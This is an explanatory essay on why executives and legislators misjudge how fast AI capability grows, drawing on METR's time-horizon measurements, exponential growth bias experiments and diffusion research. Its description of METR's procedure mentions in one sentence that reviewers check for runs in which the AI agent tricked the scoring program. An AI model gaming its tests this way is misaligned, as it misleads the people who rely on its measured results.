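# Why organisational decision-makers misjudge the pace of AI capability gains

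## What the pace of AI means and the ways to misjudge it

The pace of AI capability gains is how quickly the best AI systems become able to do things that earlier systems could not. Researchers have been measuring it since 2025. By the best-known measure, the length of software task that an AI system can complete has been doubling every few months.

Most of the people who have to act on such numbers are executives, board members, public officials and legislators rather than researchers. Their decisions usually outlast the current AI systems. A company that signs a three-year contract for customer support is in effect estimating what AI will be able to do in the third year, and a parliament that passes a law taking effect in two years is making a similar estimate. A parliament that underestimates progress may regulate systems that nobody uses any more, while a company that overestimates it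 may dismiss its support staff, find that the new product disappoints, and have to hire them back.

### Capability, adoption and effect

People often use "progress" for three quantities. Capability is what the best available AI systems can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use a technology. Economists and sociologists call a technology's spread over time diffusion. Effect is the change in output, jobs, costs or harm that follows from use.

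Suppose that an AI system, given a fault report and the code of a company's billing software, attempts repairs that would take an experienced programmer two hours, and succeeds half the time. That is a fact about its capability, even if no billing department has heard of it. Adoption is the share of companies that hand such faults to the system. It may stay small for a long time, because a company first has to settle who may see customer data, who checks the repairs and who answers for a wrong invoice. The effect is what changes as a result, such as customers waiting fewer days for a correction, the company paying for fewer contractor hours, and the system occasionally introducing a fault that nobody catches.

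AI's effect is hard to measure even where people use it heavily. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studies how much AI speeds up software developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers now run AI agents (systems that work through a task step by step, using tools) on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. If a programmer spends an afternoon supervising agents on four billing faults, it is unclear how long any one repair took.

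### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

The testers start with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.

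The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. METR uses a logistic curve, which in one common notation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects how capable the agent is, and b reflects how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses p = 0.5, or 2 to the power a/b. The 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which the odds of success are four to one. For example, if each doubling of length halves the odds, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of half an hour. The 80% horizon matters more to a manager who needs reliable billing repairs.

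The measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

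### Doubling time

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d, the horizon after time T is H · 2^(T/d). Small differences in d produce large differences in the horizon over the two or three years that a plan or a law has to cover.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table applies each doubling time to a system that starts with a horizon of one hour.

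| Doubling time | Trend it describes | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | models since 2019 | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 131 days | models since 2023 | 7 hours | 48 hours |
| 89 days | models since 2024 | 17 hours | 300 hours |

Someone who extends last year's gain in a straight line will miss most of the growth in the last column. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias.

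For planners, the growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A possible bias that remains untested is that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

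The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old collection to 131 with the new tasks, because older models scored lower on them and some recent ones scored higher.

The same multiple in time horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed that easy range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the fast growth since 2023 probably comes from the way time horizons are measured. But growth was also fast beyond that range. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to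 its published results in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 that December, and the rise from 60 to 320 minutes is a doubling about every three and a half months. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so a small rise in a score can correspond to a large rise in ability, or the reverse.

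### Where the pace stood in November 2026

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable time-horizon estimates above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, the exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

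The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024 but gave the same caution about tasks whose results are hard to verify. In the billing department, a test shows within minutes whether a repair works, but no such test shows whether the company should replace the whole billing system.

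For METR's other report that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

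The main public evidence on acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index, which statistically combines many tests into one scale because a single test soon stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included the models of all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

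Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The direction of the estimate is fairly secure, since the whole interval on the index is above 1, but confidence in its size depends partly on trusting METR.

The estimate also bears on whether any fixed doubling time will hold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats capability in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as the product of training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally,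 labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. After allowing for each improvement being harder to find than the last, she arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The equal weighting is an assumption, and she calls the result very uncertain. But if researchers are working at anything like that speed, capability growth could accelerate again, and a plan built on today's doubling time would be too slow.

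### Three errors

A planner can start from an outdated picture of what AI can do now. At a doubling every 131 days, an impression formed a year ago is too low by a factor of seven. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes the same problem with annual reviews. Even an official who tries every new public product sees only part of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that the rate of progress has barely changed, because the case for a doubled rate depends on including the models the company has kept for internal use.

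Decision-makers can also know what AI can do today and still misjudge how fast it is improving. Two officials who agree that the horizon today is one hour, but assume doubling times of 196 and 89 days, will differ more than twentyfold in the horizon they expect in two years. Specialists misjudge the rate too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for the best model had already reached about 12 hours by early March.

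The remaining error is to infer AI's effect from its capability. An executive reads that AI systems can do eight-hour tasks and concludes that they can do a programmer's working day. METR gives three reasons why this does not follow: its human completion times are closer to a newcomer's than to those of an employee who knows the project, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and are not scored automatically. Headlines make this error easier to make. AP (2026) summed up the November assessment as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the interval and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

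Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He converted his benchmark figures from the Epoch index rather than measuring them directly, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, but a factor of 30 would be hard to explain that way alone.

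These errors can cancel out. An executive who believes that AI is as weak as it was two years ago, and that whatever it can do will replace staff at once, may still make a reasonable forecast of next year's headcount. The same executive would be badly wrong about security, because attackers can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A survey cannot separate the errors if its only question is how much AI will change the business.

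### Four views of how leaders go wrong

Psychologists who study judgement hold that people underestimate compounding growth because they project it as a straight line. Researchers who study organisations and how innovations spread hold that news of what AI can do reaches leaders late and diluted, so they rely on outdated information. Critics of AI hype say that leaders overrate AI because they take sales claims and impressive demonstrations as proof of what it will do in their own organisation. Some economists argue that leaders who expect slow change are mostly right, since adopting AI and reorganising work take years however fast capability grows.

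## First view: people read compounding growth as a straight line

The psychologists' case is the oldest of the four, and most of its evidence comes from studies outside AI, in which students continued columns of numbers or savers guessed how much an account would hold at retirement. Psychologists argue that people who misjudge compound interest will also misjudge an AI time horizon that doubles every few months.

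### The founding experiments

The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published the first experiment on this in 1975. They gave people short series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue each one by intuition. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the last, so after five more steps it reaches 22,026. A straight-line estimate, which adds the last gain of 93 at each step, gives 613.

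The answers fitted a simple formula. If each step really multiplies the figure by e^b, people continued the series as though each step multiplied it by

k · e^(βb)

β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and k is their general readiness to name large numbers. A person with β = 1 and k = 1 forecasts correctly. In a 1977 follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that for most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The value of k was usually 1 or a little more. In the example, a β of 0.20 and a k of 1 give a forecast of about 400, and raising k to 1.1 gives about 650.

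When these people extrapolated one year at a time, they multiplied by the same factor at every step, so they were projecting exponential growth rather than a straight line, but the factor was too small. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe this as the correct rule with the wrong parameters. A manager with this form of the bias would agree that AI progress compounds but, with a β of 0.20, would plan on a doubling time five times too long.

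In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers also tested whether more information helps, by showing 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven points. Students who saw three points gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. People probably judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when the same growth is divided into more points. If this carries over to AI, an executive who reads about every new model may underestimate the trend more than one who looks once a year. But the study was a classroom exercise with 20 seconds for each problem, so it is weak evidence about executives.

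### A model from household finance

Economists took up the idea because compound interest let them test it on a large scale. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to estimate the interest rate on a loan from its repayments. About 98% guessed too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. They also used financial advice more and gained more from it, so the bias does less harm when someone else does the calculations. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected 40 years of retirement savings to grow in a straight line.

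The most useful formal model comes from Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. Suppose that one dollar grows at a constant rate i for T periods. The person believes that it will become

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) · i · T

The parameter α measures how accurately a person perceives compound growth. At α = 1 the second term vanishes and the forecast is correct. At α = 0 the formula reduces to 1 + iT, a straight line. In between, the person behaves as if a share α of the interest compounded at the reduced rate αi and the rest earned no further interest. Over a single period every value of α gives the right answer, which matches the behaviour of Levy and Tasoff's participants, about three-quarters of whom correctly calculated one period of interest.

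They estimated α for 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% each period, and participants had to say what a second asset, which does not grow, must be worth to match it after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and treating the growth as a straight line gives $300. Participants had a week, could use any tool, and earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the truth. The median α was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375 on this question. A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were fully accurate.

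Among the 296 people whose finances Levy and Tasoff could match to their answers, a person who was fully accurate about compounding had accumulated 55% to 90% more assets than a fully biased person of similar age, income and education. Levy and Tasoff caution that this is a correlation. Understanding compounding may help people build wealth, but people may also learn about compounding from having wealth.

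### What the bias does to a time horizon

If an AI system has a time horizon of one hour that doubles every four months, the horizon doubles six times in two years and reaches 64 hours. In the model, each four-month period has a growth rate of 100%, or i = 1. The table compares the correct forecast with those of a person of median accuracy, someone who halves the exponent, and someone who saw the horizon rise from one hour to two and adds an hour every four months.

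| Months ahead | Correct | Median accuracy (α = 0.53) | Half the exponent | Straight line (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.3 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 5 hours | 2.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours |

The straight-line forecast is exactly right after four months, so a company that checks it only once, at the first quarterly review, will find nothing wrong. After a year the forecast is half the true figure, and after two years about a ninth. The error is so large because growth is so fast. At 5% a period over 20 periods, someone who ignores compounding entirely undershoots by only 25%, which a household may never notice.

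The size of the error also depends on the period used to state the growth. A fully biased person who is told that the horizon grows eightfold a year adds seven hours for each year and expects 15 hours after two years, about twice the forecast of someone who thinks in four-month steps. Levy and Tasoff point out that lenders can exploit the same effect in reverse by quoting interest over short periods. A British payday lender advertised its loans at 1% a day, which compounds to 3,778% a year. By this logic, a briefing for a minister should state growth over a year or longer.

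People also underestimate how much difference slower growth would make. If a one-hour horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would reach eight hours after two years instead of 64. A straight-line thinker expects four hours instead of seven, and so sees little gain from the slowdown. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a COVID-19 experiment in which participants forecast the spread of a disease at a high and a low growth rate, and estimated how much of that spread the slowdown would prevent. Among those asked for the second estimate first, 66% in one version of the task and 76% in another gave an answer smaller than the gap between their own two forecasts. An official with the same habit would underestimate both AI progress and the value of any measure that slowed it.

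### What people guess about AI

Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah tested this account directly on AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, which reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' summary, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that people reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Exponential growth is easy to miscalculate, and the summary itself contains such an error. It quotes Meikle offering a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and gives the value of the penny as more than 184 billion dollars, when the correct figure is about 184 million billion.

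*Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's (2018) doctoral dissertation, describes six earlier studies in detail. In all six, the participants were Americans who earned between 10 and 30 cents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Meikle tested the arithmetic alone by telling 455 people that a bank would pay a fixed return on one dollar and asking them to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. At a 10% return, 61% guessed too low for 20 years, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. The median error was $3.73, exactly the error from answering $3, the straight-line sum. At 50%, nearly 98% guessed too low. At 100%, a dollar becomes about $1.05 million in 20 years, and the median participant missed by $1.03 million. These were unaided guesses about enormous growth rates, but a horizon that doubles every four months grows by 700% a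 year.

In September 2017, another study asked 213 people when computers had done, or would be able to do, twelve tasks, four of which Meikle counted as already done. The median guess was 2020 for beating a professional poker player and for beating a human at matching images, though computers had done both by 2017. For identifying types of cancer, the median was 2030, and 15% said computers would never do it. Meikle attributes these answers to exponential growth bias, but they are weak evidence for it, because someone who had not heard that a computer won at poker could get the date wrong whatever they believed about growth. Meikle's date of 2016 for identifying cancer is also generous, and many doctors would have disputed it.

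Meikle's comparison of lay people with AI researchers went against his argument. He asked 388 lay people the questions that earlier surveys had put to researchers, and the lay people gave earlier dates. For an even chance of machines able to do most human professions, the researchers' median date was 2045 and the lay people's was 2040. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell the machine from a person by typed conversation, the researchers said 2040 and the lay people 2030. The surveys of researchers were four to eight years older, and Meikle suggests that specialists may dwell on the obstacles they know. Still, people who failed badly on questions about compounding dollars gave earlier dates than specialists when asked to give a year for AI milestones. They were probably not extrapolating. If so, their errors about dollars are weak evidence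 of how they form a view of AI.

### When people dislike the answer

Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would prefer, is a different fault from bad arithmetic. A calculator can correct the arithmetic, but it does not help when someone rejects the answer because it is unwelcome.

In one study, Meikle did the arithmetic for participants. He asked 802 people how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and at what rate computers become more intelligent each year, with options from 1% to 250%. Half of them compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans. He then calculated what each person's two answers implied. For example, someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers were improving by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Participants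 then rated their agreement with the implication on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agreement averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the gap to a wish for humans to stay on top, since participants chose their own premises and did not have to do the calculation.

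That interpretation is open to doubt. Both averages lie above 4, the middle of the scale, so "reject" is too strong a word for the typical answer. Computers are also more likely to outdo chimpanzees than to outdo people, whatever people wish. And a person who learns that growth of 50% a year leads to a 600,000-fold advantage may sensibly conclude that the premise is wrong and that such growth cannot last for 50 years.

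Two further studies changed only how pleasant the outcome was. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks humans do today. Some versions added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and others that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. But the lower agreement may not come only from the unpleasantness, because someone may accept that AI will have the capability and doubt, for good economic reasons, that it will create mass unemployment.

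In the last study, 909 people read that computers would either help with or replace a growing number of American jobs. The yearly increase was a constant 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50%. They then judged whether this would extend to essentially all jobs by a date that Meikle had set for each rate: 4516, 2101 or 2055. They found help more believable than replacement, by 4.09 to 3.48, and slow growth more believable than fast growth. At 50% a year, computers would reach every job by about 2038, 17 years before the stated date, yet people still believed this forecast less than the one dated 4516. Disliking the outcome did not make people underestimate fast growth significantly more. On this evidence, doubting unwelcome forecasts and underestimating fast growth are separate faults, and an organisation needs a separate remedy for each.

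A company can therefore reject a correct forecast for reasons unrelated to its quality. A director whose division would shrink if the forecast came true has a strong incentive to look for flaws in it, and will find some. Meikle's participants had much less at stake than such a director.

### Attempts to correct the error

The arithmetic is the easier fault to correct, though researchers disagree about how easy. Levy and Tasoff gave a third of their participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rates. Their answers did not improve, even though the graph made some of the questions almost trivial, probably because the people who would use a graph were already using a calculator. Only 6% reported using an online calculator, and their median α was 0.96. However, Levy and Tasoff also cite a study in rural China in which explaining compounding face to face, combined with financial advice,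 raised savings considerably.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

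In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine growth as a straight line and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses came closer to the true curve, and they supported social distancing more. In the third, all participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to estimate the number on four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others', and they too supported restrictions more.

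This seems to contradict the 1970s experiments, in which forecasting year by year made no difference. Lammers and colleagues suggest that a threat to people's lives made them more willing to learn. A simpler explanation may be that Wagenaar's students had to work out the growth rate from the figures and got it wrong, so taking small steps only repeated the mistake. The Americans knew the doubling time and only had to apply it. A planner with METR's published doubling times is in the same position as the Americans, and could fill in a forecast for every four months in a few minutes.

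How the curve is drawn also matters. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs. Their predictions were far too low when the vertical axis had equal steps, and much closer when it was logarithmic, so that each step up multiplied the number of cases. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, and Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that 521 people extended linear trends precisely and almost without bias. A board that sees AI time horizons on a logarithmic axis should be able to extend the line, though somebody would then need to convert its height back into hours.

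Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series instead of rising ones, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The typical share of the exponent that students took into account rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of them forecast correctly, while the weakest quarter hardly improved. A falling series for AI would be the number of pieces a 64-hour project must be split into so that each fits within the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the number of pieces runs 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Real projects do not split so neatly, but most readers would see where that series is heading.

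Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, objects to how scientists cited the 1975 experiment during the pandemic, and presents it as a case of flawed research becoming self-fulfilling. His criticism weakens any claim that relies on the 1975 numbers, including the β of 0.20. The evidence for the bias does not depend on that one experiment, since Levy and Tasoff found it with other questions, a representative sample and payment for accuracy.

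### Whether executives and officials share the bias

None of these experiments tested executives, ministers or legislators, so the evidence that they share the bias is indirect. Levy and Tasoff found that accuracy was unrelated to education or age, so a degree and a long career may not help. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with mathematical training and people with relevant experience also underestimated growth. They report that the people who know least about exponential growth, and always think in straight lines, are especially sure of their forecasts.

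Their example of a leader is Donald Trump, who in early 2020 kept pointing to the low number of American Covid cases. But he may have understood doubling and played down the epidemic to avoid alarming voters, and we can't tell from his public remarks whether he did.

At least one group has planned successfully around exponential growth. Meikle recalls that when biochemists set out in 1990 to transcribe the human genome within 15 years, they had transcribed one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that rate the work would have taken 10,000 years, but they counted on exponential gains in computing speed and finished in 13. People whose profession depends on a growth curve can evidently learn to plan by it. Most boards and ministries have had no such training, but they can hire people who have, and a forecast calculated in a spreadsheet doesn't rely on anyone's intuition. The bias therefore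 matters most in decisions made without such a calculation.

### Curves that bend

Participants in the experiments are wrong to expect growth to slow, because the task specifies that it will not. Outside the laboratory, growth usually does slow. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most exponential processes reach some limit, so an S-shaped logistic curve may describe the long run better. People who lower their forecasts may be drawing on experience of epidemics that died out and markets that became saturated. A straight line is also a reasonable rule of thumb in ordinary work. Dutt and Gonzalez cite research in which simple linear models predicted better than experts.

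The early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour, almost doubles every four months at first, and levels off at 100 hours. After eight months it is 3.9 hours, compared with 4 on an exponential curve, a difference far too small for METR's tests to detect. After two years it is 39 hours, compared with 64. If the ceiling is ten hours instead, the two-year figure is 8.8 hours, and the straight-line forecast of seven is much closer than the exponential forecast of 64.

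*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, describes a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. The essay calls repeated underestimates of AI "exponential blindness". The two models did not rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling, but they were evidence against an imminent plateau, and METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024. Because of that acceleration, the tendency to read exponential growth as a straight line cannot explain every underestimate. Someone who correctly extended the pre-2024 exponential would also have guessed too low, as did some forecasters who knew the trend well.

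Exponential thinking can also mislead when it is applied to the wrong quantity. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said 2025 or 2030. A hundred lay people gave a median of 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that they underestimated progress. But people were still driving nearly all of those miles at the end of 2026, and the lay people's date may turn out to be closer. The question was about adoption, which depends on how fast Americans replace their cars and on what regulators allow.

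The largest gap in this account is that executives rarely see a series of growth figures. Participants in these studies received five clean figures, or a rate and a starting sum, and misjudged the growth. An executive is more likely to have a vendor's presentation, a newspaper article about a new model and a memory of trying a chatbot the year before. Exponential growth bias can distort a forecast only when someone has data to extrapolate, and many leaders' estimates of AI may go wrong before that point.

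## Second view: organisations learn about AI late

Researchers who study organisations and how innovations spread think many leaders misjudge AI because they start from old information. Even a perfect calculation of growth gives the wrong answer if the starting figure is old. In these researchers' view, an able, numerate executive who is open-minded about AI can still underestimate it, because their knowledge comes from a pilot that ended last spring, a friend at another company, or a report that four departments have edited.

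### How far off an old picture is

If capability doubles every d months, anyone who mistakes a picture that is L months old for the present state of AI underestimates it by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table applies this to two doubling times. Seven months is slightly slower than METR's trend for models since 2019, and 3.6 months is close to the pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Age of the picture | Too low by, if capability doubles every 7 months | Too low by, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
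|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

An executive who is always a year behind underestimates the length of task AI can handle by a constant factor, but the gap in hours widens. At the faster pace, when the best system can handle one-hour tasks, this executive thinks it can handle six-minute tasks. A year later, the system can handle ten-hour tasks and the executive thinks it can handle one-hour tasks.

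While the pace is steady, such an executive still sees the growth rate correctly, because last year's systems were improving as fast as this year's. Anyone who knows how old their picture is can correct it by multiplying the horizon they remember by 2^(L/d). A director who remembers a coding assistant managing half-hour jobs a year ago should expect five-hour jobs today if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But few people date their impressions, and an impression from a demonstration feels current until something replaces it.

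If someone starts from outdated information and also projects growth as a straight line, the two errors multiply. In the earlier example of a one-hour horizon that doubles every four months, the straight-line forecast for two years ahead was seven hours instead of 64. Someone whose information is a year old starts from seven and a half minutes, adds another seven and a half minutes every four months, and expects about 53 minutes, which is too low by a factor of 73.

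### Where the months come from

Some of the delay arises before an organisation has decided anything. Many employees know AI from a free version, which often runs on a smaller or older model than the paid one. A company's own assistant may still run on the model the supplier offered when the company signed the contract. Executives use AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so they have few chances to notice a change.

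Careful management adds to the delay. An insurer might start testing an AI system for handling claims in March. The pilot runs until August, the claims department reports in September, the board approves the money in November, and after a tender the system goes into service the following March. Nobody has been slow, yet the board in November relies on tests that began eight months earlier. After a year of service, unless someone has repeated the tests, the company's estimate of what AI can do with a claim is 24 months old, and so between 11 and 100 times too low. If the supplier has replaced the underlying model in the meantime, the company is paying for abilities it doesn't know about.

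Public budgets can take even longer. American federal agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before its fiscal year begins. By the end of that fiscal year, an estimate of AI capability made at the first planning meeting is about 30 months old. If nobody has revised it, it is too low by a factor of about 20, even at the slower pace.

*The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the views of Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. He cites one survey in which 65% of directors of public companies called AI the top issue on their board's agenda, and another in which only 29% of leaders said that their board had the right expertise to advise on putting it to use. McManus blames companies' slowness on a shortage of skilled people, caution and self-protection.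 He makes his living from such advice and gives no figures for the delays, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. But the two surveys suggest that many boards discuss AI without anyone present who could tell them that their understanding of it is out of date.

### Learning from peers

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the American sociologist Everett Rogers brought together research on how new ideas and tools spread. He treated diffusion as a form of communication, in which news of an innovation travels through particular channels among people who know or watch one another. A few pioneers judge an innovation by technical evidence, but most people rely on the experience of others like themselves who have already tried it. Early research followed American farmers who switched to hybrid seed corn. They often first heard of the seed from a salesman, but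 their neighbours convinced them.

This is a sensible way to decide, since a neighbour farms the same soil and earns no commission. Officials seem to reason similarly. Nakajima (2021) asked American state and local education officials to choose between research studies with different features. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies.

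Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the influence of peers into a formula in 1969. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already adopted a product, and f the rate at which new ones adopt it. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now is

f / (1 − F) = p + q · F

The number p stands for influences from outside, such as advertising and news, and q for the influence of people who have already adopted. Across many products the average values are about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. At launch, then, a potential buyer has a 3% chance of adopting within the year. Once half of all eventual buyers have adopted, the rate is 22% a year. Starting from zero, the share after t years is

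F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

New adoption peaks after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years, which is 6.2 years with these values. Only 9% of eventual buyers have adopted after two years, 15% after three, and 46% by the peak.

At these rates, a manager who knows ten similar companies must wait a little over two years from launch until one of them has adopted. If that company then needs a year to install the tool and judge the results, the manager hears about a system from a year earlier, which is three to ten times weaker than the current one. Adoption peaks after six years, by which time capability that doubles every seven months has doubled more than ten times.

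Peers' reports of AI failures also go out of date faster than their reports of successes. If a peer says that AI handled its invoices well, later systems can almost certainly do so too. A report that AI failed may be wrong within months, but managers repeat remarks like "we tried that and it didn't work" for years. Someone who weighs both kinds of report equally will be too pessimistic, even if every report was accurate at the time.

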